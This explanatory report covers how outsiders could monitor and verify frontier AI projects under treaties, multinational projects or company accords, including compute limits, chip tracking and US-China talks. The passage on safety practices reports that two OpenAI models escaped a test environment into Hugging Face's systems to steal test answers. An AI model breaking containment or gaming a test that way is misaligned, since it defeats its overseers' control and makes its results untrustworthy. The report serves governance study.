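# Monitoring and verifying a large AI project under a treaty or international collaboration

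## What a large AI project is and what outsiders would check

Outsiders use monitoring and verification to find out what AI a company or government is building and whether it keeps its commitments about that work. A commitment might cap the number of chips a project uses, slow its development of more capable models, or require certain safety tests. The operator is the party whose project is being monitored, and the verifier is the party that checks it, which could be a rival or partner state, an international body, an auditor, or another AI company. The field borrows a good deal from nuclear arms control, and both exist because the parties do not trust each other.

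### The parts of a project

A frontier AI project builds models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Its equipment includes AI chips, such as the Nvidia H100, which do the arithmetic, and data centers, which house the chips by the hundred thousand. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles from public evidence, ranks first a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon and the AI company Anthropic built. In November 2026, the site's computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for the computing hardware.

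All that electricity turns into heat, so a large site needs cooling equipment that can be seen in satellite images. Analysts at Epoch AI measure this equipment, read permits and company announcements, and use what they find to estimate the site's power capacity. They estimate that their figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. This is precise enough to show that a giant project exists, but not to show whether its operator is keeping a promise to stay under 1,000 megawatts.

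A building also doesn't show whose project it serves. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, mostly rent their computing capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI owns the data center Colossus 1 and develops its own models, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the data center's user. A verifier who added up chips by owner would count those in Colossus 1 toward SpaceXAI's project instead of Anthropic's, and so get the size of both projects wrong.

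The rest of a project consists of staff, training data, algorithms (the methods that determine how much ability a given amount of computing yields) and model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves). Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, each performing a finite, known number of operations a second, while data, code and models cost almost nothing to copy. Staff are harder to track than chips but easier than data, code and models, since researchers publish papers and speak at conferences unless their employer stops them.

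### Training, inference and the units of compute

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. In a simple case, the model predicts the next word of a text, the training program adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Most chips that can do one can also do the other, which makes verification harder because an operator can always claim that it is only serving customers. In the *Summary* of its verification research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe under current conditions, treats that claim as one of the main things to check.

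Compute is the processing power that training and inference use. Ten chips running for one day supply as much compute as one chip running for ten days. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, the run would take one chip 5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 100,000 chips about 58 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real run takes longer.

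Chips also differ, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents to compare them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) treats one H100 as worth about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The million Trainium2 chips that analysts estimated were at New Carlisle in January 2026 are therefore equivalent to about 670,000 H100s.

Any such limit soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If only the world's largest training run would exceed a limit this year, several companies might exceed it next year.

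### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

An operator's declaration is its own statement of what hardware it has and what work it runs. Suppose an operator declares 200,000 H100-equivalents at a certain site. An analyst who photographs the site every month and notes each new chiller is monitoring it. Monitoring needs no agreement, and Epoch AI monitors companies that have made no commitments to it. Verification is using evidence such as the photographs to judge whether the declaration is true and whether the operator has stayed within a limit it accepted. It requires a commitment precise enough that evidence could show it had been broken. Brundage and colleagues similarly define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement on which evidence and argument can bear. They ask for better evidence than developers usually give, but not for certainty.

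Enforcement is what others do once they have reached a judgement. A regulator can fine a company in its own country, but no such authority exists between states, as Brundage and colleagues stress in an appendix on arms control. Governments that catch a cheat must respond themselves, with sanctions, a weapons program of their own or, in extreme cases, force. A treaty's inspections can show that a response is due, but they can't make governments willing to respond. The appendix gives the example of Bashar al-Assad's use of chemical weapons against Syrian civilians, which the world condemned but did very little about.

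### What outsiders want to know, and why

Outsiders want to know how large a project is, how fast it is advancing, and whether its operator keeps its safety commitments. They have the most evidence about its size, less about its rate of progress, and the least about whether the operator keeps those commitments.

A project's size is the easiest thing for outsiders to check, because satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment. Its progress is harder to check. Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's ability, which MIRI calls useful though imperfect. Algorithms improve, so the same chips yield more, and the big training run that most compute rules focus on is a small part of the research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released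 models. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and other research. AI also now does part of the research itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Satellites could not have detected this, and the figure is public because Anthropic chose to publish it.

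Safety practices are even harder to check, since they consist largely of what people do in private with models the public may never see. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI later announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. That may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it without a right of inspection.

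Many developers think everyone would be safer if all of them slowed down, but a developer that slows down alone loses ground to the rest and gains no safety if they carry on. Each will therefore hold back only if it can check that the others are doing the same, so a promise nobody can verify is not enough. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observes that rivals may all prefer more testing, or even prefer to forgo some dangerous kind of model, and still race because none can tell whether the others are being equally careful. The START treaties on nuclear arms offer a precedent for solving this problem. Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random, and in exchange it gained certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

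Verification helps parties that would accept restraint if it were mutual. A government determined to win the race regardless of what others do has no reason to let inspectors in. If it signs an agreement anyway, inspectors will at best discover that it is cheating.

### How the idea developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed most of these matters in *Superintelligence* (2014), when the leading AI projects were tiny by present standards. In the fifth chapter, he asks how large a project will be the first to build machine intelligence far beyond the human level, and he does not think one can say. It might take a huge research program, a small group, or conceivably a lone hacker. The project will probably be big if the system has many parts that engineers must tune to work together. But a handful of people might manage if success depends on getting a few basic principles right, especially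 if most earlier progress is in the open literature. Bostrom also distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators, but the US military controlled it and answered to the government and ultimately the voters.

Bostrom argued that the difficulty of monitoring such projects depends on the aim. To keep track of the leader, it may be enough to watch the few best-funded projects. To prevent all unauthorized work, a state would need far more intrusive surveillance, since many small groups can make at least some progress. Projects that need a lot of physical equipment are easier to watch, but AI research, he wrote, requires only a personal computer. He suggested watching researchers, since most capable ones leave trails such as papers, degrees, conference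 talks and correspondence. A secret project could pass as ordinary software development unless skilled analysts, who are scarce, read its code closely. Bostrom did not rule out a total intelligence failure. Agencies might not understand what they were seeing, and even if they did, political leaders might not listen. Roosevelt, for example, remained skeptical of the atomic bomb project even after it had reached full scale.

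Bostrom is cautious about international collaboration. He thinks effective monitoring makes it more likely but is not required, because a joint project that pools many countries' resources has a good chance of succeeding first if any rival has to stay small to escape notice. The usual models of scientific cooperation do not reassure him much, since countries built the Large Hadron Collider and the International Space Station together mainly to share the cost. When a technology is decisive for national security, a country that believes it can succeed alone may choose to do so, or it may stay out of a joint project for fear that its partners will divert the results to secret programs at home. When Reagan offered to share missile-defense technology with the Soviet Union at the 1986 Reykjavík summit, Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse and objected that the Americans would not even share their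 technology for milking cows.

Frontier AI has turned out to need physical capital on a scale few other industries match, which by Bostrom's own reasoning makes the largest projects easier to monitor than he feared. His point about small groups with good ideas has held up better, since a new algorithm may still come from one person or a small group.

Six years later, 59 authors from companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Brundage and colleagues started from a more everyday complaint, that many AI companies had adopted ethical principles but outsiders could not tell whether they followed them. They wanted a developer, for example, to be able to find out whether its competitors will follow good practice or cut corners to get ahead. They warned that a race to the bottom becomes more likely when nobody can answer that question. Most of their proposals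 concern audits, accident reporting, records of how developers built a system, and secure hardware. They discuss treaties briefly and tentatively, and they think a broad ban on military AI is unlikely to succeed because the technology has so many uses.

Shavit turned their point about hardware into a design in which chips would keep occasional records that inspectors could compare with the operator's account of its training. He based it on nuclear inspections. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency exists partly to check which is happening. AI chips pose a similar problem, because a beneficial model and a criminal one may need identical hardware. Shavit acknowledges that the scheme works only while the most dangerous models require very large training runs. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips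 without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all. Once somebody has trained a forbidden model, copies of its weights can spread undetected. Shavit wrote that he was offering a list of open problems and nothing ready to build.

### The July 2026 letter

This was mainly a concern for specialists until 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 signers (Willison, 2026). They include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan,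 who leads AI safety work at Google.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress, though they did not call for a slowdown. They argued that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control the results, so society may need the option to gain time. But the signers said every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress."

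The signers conceded in public that they could not stop by themselves. Experts who spoke to Nolan said the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at the same time, and a way to verify that a slowdown is really happening. The request could also be a way for companies to sound responsible while they carry on, since it requires nothing of them today. Axios points to the financial pressure against slowing down, with about 40% of the US stock market now dependent on expectations about AI.

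The statement names no particular tool and does not use the word "verification". *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the matter, gives some examples. An operator might have to prove that certain chips run only inference, or that the model doing its internal research is one that passed agreed tests. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement and added a comment that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

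## Treaties, joint projects and company accords: who watches whom

The signers of the July letter wanted tools for pacing AI but did not say who would use them on whom. That depends on the kind of agreement. If states keep separate national projects and accept limits on them, rivals watch each other. If states pool their work in one project, its members watch it from inside. If companies make an accord among themselves, they can have an auditor check whether they comply.

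| Arrangement | Main verifier | Access | What the verifier still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on rival national projects | Rival states, perhaps with an international body | Declared sites and chips, interviews with researchers, and whatever intelligence agencies collect | Undeclared chips, and research that needs few chips |
| One project run by several states | The members' own staff | Code, experiments, models and safety tests, as far as each person's job allows | Members' secret work at home, and projects outside the collaboration |
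| Accord between companies | An auditor, or occasionally another company | The records and systems that the contract opens | Companies that didn't sign, and government projects |

### Limits on rival national projects

MIRI has drafted a full treaty of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until researchers know how to build such a system safely, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of the agreement's executive council. They would then recruit nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that still refuse.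 Scher and colleagues want worldwide coverage because a pause by only a few countries would cause little delay. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the US paused alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if China paused too.

The coalition would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the upper limit. Even DeepSeek-R1, a much smaller Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal to train again. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the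 chips inside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later make many inspections unnecessary.

A cap on training compute alone would not limit AI abilities for long, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years and 15 in eight, few enough that the draft agreement would let anyone keep them unmonitored. They therefore also want to ban research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

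Research leaves much less to inspect than a data center does. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They also suggest that inspectors who oversee the permitted medium-sized training runs examine the methods used, because a novel algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. This check would miss a laboratory that saved its discovery for later instead of using it in a monitored run.

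The US and China would do much of the checking themselves. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register of chips because each country would assume the other was hiding some. Intelligence agencies and police would first have to find the existing chips so that inspectors could monitor them. An American inspector in a Chinese data center could then count its chips and try to establish whether they were training a new model or only running an existing one. The inspector would learn nothing there about a second data center that China had not declared.

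Parts of the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and that a halt must come before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI development. After that point, the coalition would also have to control inference, because copies of the finished model could do the forbidden research. This would require more invasive measures than the draft contains. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026, so a coalition formed now would probably need at least some of those measures.

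Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their plan, including giving up the American lead and exposing sensitive information to inspectors. Governments could also misuse the systems that track researchers and computers, though Scher and colleagues think a private company's unsupervised superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Because the plan leaves the chips in existence, a country that openly broke the agreement could quickly start a large training run. If everyone had dismantled their chips and factories, that country might need a decade to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using the AI they already have.

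The other detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a course called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Their deal bans "runaway intelligence explosions", in which AI improves AI faster than people can manage. Change would be slower than the group otherwise expects, but still fast. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s under the plan.

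*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the scenario, describes how the two countries would check each other by tracking 98.5% of AI chips through audited data centers called "whitesites". AI would advance rapidly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of a human genius while researchers worked on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The countries would then allow millions of such AIs into use. The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible.

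Monitoring 98.5% of chips could still leave enough unmonitored for a large training run. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000, enough to perform Grok 4's training computation in about 19 days at full speed. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, and Scher and colleagues make the same point about new chips that greatly outnumber the old stock. The percentage also doesn't show whether the unmonitored chips are scattered in small lots or gathered in one secret building, which would be far more dangerous.

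Plan A is also harder to verify than the MIRI draft. Under the MIRI draft's halt, inspectors can treat any large new training run as a violation. Plan A allows large runs for years, so inspectors have to distinguish permitted progress from the beginning of a runaway. But a government would give up much less by signing Plan A, which may matter more if the alternative is no agreement.

Even perfect inspections wouldn't settle whether the United States or China comes out ahead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman asks who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites with military connections. In Friedman's reading, Plan A secures China's agreement by offering access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American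 advantage, Beijing would see it as containment enforced by technology. This is a strong objection, because verifying that both countries obey a limit doesn't give the country that loses by it a reason to accept it.

### One project run by several states

Members of a joint project have their own people working inside it, so they don't have to infer what happens there from electricity use and satellite images. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. People now use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used it in 2025 for large shared computing centers in Europe, while others mean a single international laboratory for the most advanced models. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the organization to make its results generally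 available. A laboratory with the world's most capable AI could hardly publish the weights, so it would lack the openness that makes CERN easy for its members to trust.

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at a human level across all cognitive work. Member states would jointly support MAGIC, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else. The members could then go slowly, since they would have no legal competitor.

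In 2025, MacAskill and Hadshar proposed a more commercial model based on Intelsat, an international organization that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Countries invested in it and voted roughly in proportion to their use, so the US had the largest say and its partners got a stake in a system that few of them could have built. They think advanced AI will resemble satellites more than particle physics, because most of its uses will be commercial. Such an arrangement is easier to agree on among allies than between rivals, and if China stayed out, the members would still need some way to monitor it.

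How much each member of a joint project can see depends on which parts of the work its staff do. A French engineer on the training team, for example, can read the code, watch experiments fail and learn which safety tests the team skipped. An outside inspector is unlikely to discover any of this. But a project that takes security seriously will give each person access only to what their job requires, so a member whose staff all work on data cleaning will have little idea what the final model can do. Each state would therefore want its people in the teams that train, test and guard the model, and the project's rules would have to guarantee those places.

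The country that hosts the shared hardware controls the roads, the power supply and the police, and could seize the building in a crisis. Members could spread the chips over several countries, which makes seizure less useful but gives the project more sites to protect. Control of the weights is even harder to share. The members could encrypt them and divide the key so that no country could load the model without the others' consent. This protects the weights in storage, but once the model is running, the chips hold them in usable form, and the members again depend on the security of the building and the people in it.

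Secrets also spread more easily from a joint project. The Manhattan Project included a British scientific mission, and one of its members, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. An AI researcher might need to carry even less, since an important algorithm can fit on a page or in someone's memory. Bostrom worries that partners would divert results to secret programs at home, and a joint project adds to that risk by training the partners' best researchers and then sending them back. By contrast, a treaty inspector can confirm that a data center holds 50,000 chips without learning how to build a better model.

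Members of a joint project would also have to monitor the chips in each other's countries, as well as every country outside the project. MAGIC's moratorium would need chip tracking much like that in the MIRI draft, and a "CERN for AI" without a moratorium could become another competitor in the AI race. Scher and colleagues don't consider a joint project sufficient for safety either, since nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI. They do mention a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their proposed halt. In that case, the treaty would come first and the joint project would take over its inspectors.

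### An accord between companies

A company accord could start sooner than a treaty, because the voluntary coordination Schulman suggested needs no ratification and the companies already hold the records a verifier would want. The natural verifier is an auditor all the signatories accept. It could read internal test results, question engineers and tell the other companies only whether each had kept its promise. Few companies would allow competitors to inspect them directly, because each visit could reveal their methods.

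Some companies can already observe a little of what their rivals do. SpaceXAI, for example, can presumably see how much electricity Anthropic uses at Colossus 1. Cloud companies can similarly observe some of what the developers that rent from them do. They could confirm how many chips a developer declares it is using, but this would reveal little about what the chips are doing. A cloud company that competes with the developer is also a poor choice for a neutral verifier.

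An auditor under a company accord sees only what its contract allows, and the company being audited often pays for the audit. The auditor can't search a building or compel testimony. A company that dislikes the findings can change auditors or leave the accord, and the remaining signatories must then decide whether to keep holding back while a competitor doesn't. The signatories could reduce this problem by choosing and paying the auditor jointly and by requiring notice before anyone leaves. Antitrust law commonly targets agreements among competitors to restrict output, so an accord to delay new models might need government protection before it could begin.

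An American accord also would not cover Chinese companies, or secret government projects in either country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese developer would catch up after about six months. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to recognize this problem, and in September 2026 both repeated their calls for the US to coordinate with China on slowing development, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that a deal on AI safety could win Trump and Xi the Nobel Peace Prize.

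### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, but none of the meetings gave either country a right to inspect the other's AI projects. They discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing on the subject (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

In September, the US and China held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade negotiations, the Chinese commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion.

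Trump lowered expectations further on the day of the September summit in Washington by saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi, however, used the visit to urge safeguards to keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

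The summit nonetheless established a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to the term. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are otherwise almost identical. The difference in names is minor, but a treaty that limits "superintelligence" would need both governments to mean the same thing by the word.

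In both announcements, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither government committed to declaring its chips or admitting inspectors. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

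A warning channel can prevent misunderstandings, but it does little to verify anything. Each government reports on its own side, and if it reports nothing, the other can't tell whether that means nothing has gone wrong. Even an honest government can only pass on what it knows. Until OpenAI connected the July intrusion at Hugging Face to its own testing, Washington would have had no American source for a warning to Beijing that an OpenAI model was responsible.

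Some Chinese commentators want firmer rules for the channel. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster on what the November talks should cover, says the two sides must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if a country fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would make reporting an obligation, but each side would still need an independent way to discover incidents that the other concealed.

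The American agenda for November also went beyond the hotline. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the session as scheduled for that month. It is unclear whether the session took place before the month ended.

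Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that both favored "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024 about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Such promises may be useful, but they are among the hardest to verify, since satellite images and chip counts can't show whether an officer made a decision or only approved what the software recommended.

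The two countries were also still competing over hardware. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Beijing's account of the talks left out chip controls, among other subjects. The two leaders expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

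### Objections in both capitals

Trump mainly objects to restraint itself. Ten days before the September summit, he wrote that the only guardrail the US needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In Shenzhen, he supported minimum guardrails but opposed any strong regulation that would suppress the technology, positions that are compatible if the guardrails are very weak.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, has a different objection. He supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This objection applies strongly to MAGIC, which would put the world's most advanced AI under an international institution. It applies less to a bilateral treaty in which American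 inspectors check Chinese data centers on behalf of the American government. But such a treaty would also have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers, and an administration that dislikes foreign control may dislike foreign inspectors just as much.

Some in China have seen the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance. The suspicion is understandable, since American companies lead in AI, their employees are among the most vocal advocates of pacing, and their government keeps the best chips from Chinese competitors. A pause would preserve that lead if it froze everyone in place, but it would give Chinese companies time to catch up if they could keep working on permitted research or got access to American methods. The same proposal can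 therefore look unfair to both governments.

Beijing also objects to being left out. Asked in November 2026 about an agreement on AI supply chains between the US and nine other countries, the foreign ministry said countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). An Intelsat-style project among American allies would draw the same complaint. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, though it is willing to keep talking to Washington directly (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). The MIRI draft would keep a small council in control of the agreement and add other countries over time, which may suit neither China's public position nor the countries waiting to join.

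Those who favor verification reply that rivals don't need to trust each other if they can check each other's compliance. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster work on verification technology so that "mutually distrustful parties" can make agreements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has American and Chinese co-authors, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. It adds that the methods vary in maturity and still need research, testing, and the involvement of governments and companies. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have already held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019.

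This reply addresses the fear of cheating well, but it is less effective with a government that thinks the terms are unfair or doesn't want to slow down at all. The Noahpinion recommendations, for example, also advise the US to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage. A Chinese official who read both proposals might reasonably wonder whether the inspections were meant to protect the US lead rather than to keep the peace.

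A staged agreement might relieve some of the suspicion. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the full halt later. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China has learned to carry out its promises step by step instead of all at once. An agreement could build on this habit by having the other side verify each concession before the next one is due. But this would be slow, and AI might advance a good deal between steps.

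The two governments can prepare without settling these disputes. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures, so that an agreement is possible if both later want one. Plan A estimates that developing the technology would take one to two years. If that is right, a government that wants the option of an agreement by the end of 2028 has at most about a year to start, and should start now in case the work takes two years.

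## Writing commitments that can be checked

An inspector checking a promise to "pace AI" would not know what to look for. Two governments could sign it, carry on as before, and each believe it had complied. To make the promise checkable, they would have to name an activity, set a quantity, state which chips or models it covers, and agree on how to count. "Nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP" meets most of these requirements, and evidence could show that someone had broken it.

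*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a limit on the size of training runs, which an outsider can measure, as a substitute for restricting dangerous AI development and deployment directly. A direct restriction would be ideal, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write one. Most checkable commitments involve a similar substitution, which lets an operator obey the wording while defeating the purpose.

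Engineers also need to know which claims to prepare for. Amodo points out that some verification tools can check several kinds of claim while others can check only one, and asks governments and companies which claims matter most to them.

### A limit on the size of training runs

Before anyone can check a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a treaty has to define a training run and how to count its operations. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters. This includes fine-tuning a finished model and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever scored well. Chips can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an operator can't halve its total by switching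 to 8-bit numbers.

An operator can show either that its chips are incapable of a forbidden run or that they did other work. A small cluster may meet the first standard just because it is too slow. For a large one, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of its jobs, the verifier confirms that the register is correct, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Even a complete register would not show whether the jobs on it were allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats checking whether declared jobs were allowed as a separate problem from proving that a data center ran no undeclared work.

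It also isn't obvious where one run ends and another begins, so an operator could train a model to just under the limit and continue later. Scher and colleagues partly address this with a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of existing models. Negotiators would still have to decide whether to add up several such runs on one model, and whether to count the computing that another model used to write the training data. The accounts also cover only chips that the verifier knows about.

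### Chips that run only inference

A promise to run only inference on certain chips is narrower, since the verifier can ignore other chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain little data. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, connected by links that are fast enough for text but too slow for training. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. But the slow links might hamper permitted work with images and video.

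The wiring makes a very large training run impractical, but it doesn't prove the operator's claim that the chips only run inference. A group of 128 H100s running at 40% of full speed can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without any outside connection.

Inference can also contribute to training. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model to produce attempts, which another data center could use to update the weights. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer parameter updates between devices, so slow connections hinder it less.

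The promise also doesn't restrict what the model is used for. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. If such a model could do AI research, the verifier would also have to check which models the chips were running, or what work they were doing.

### A deployed model that matches the tested one

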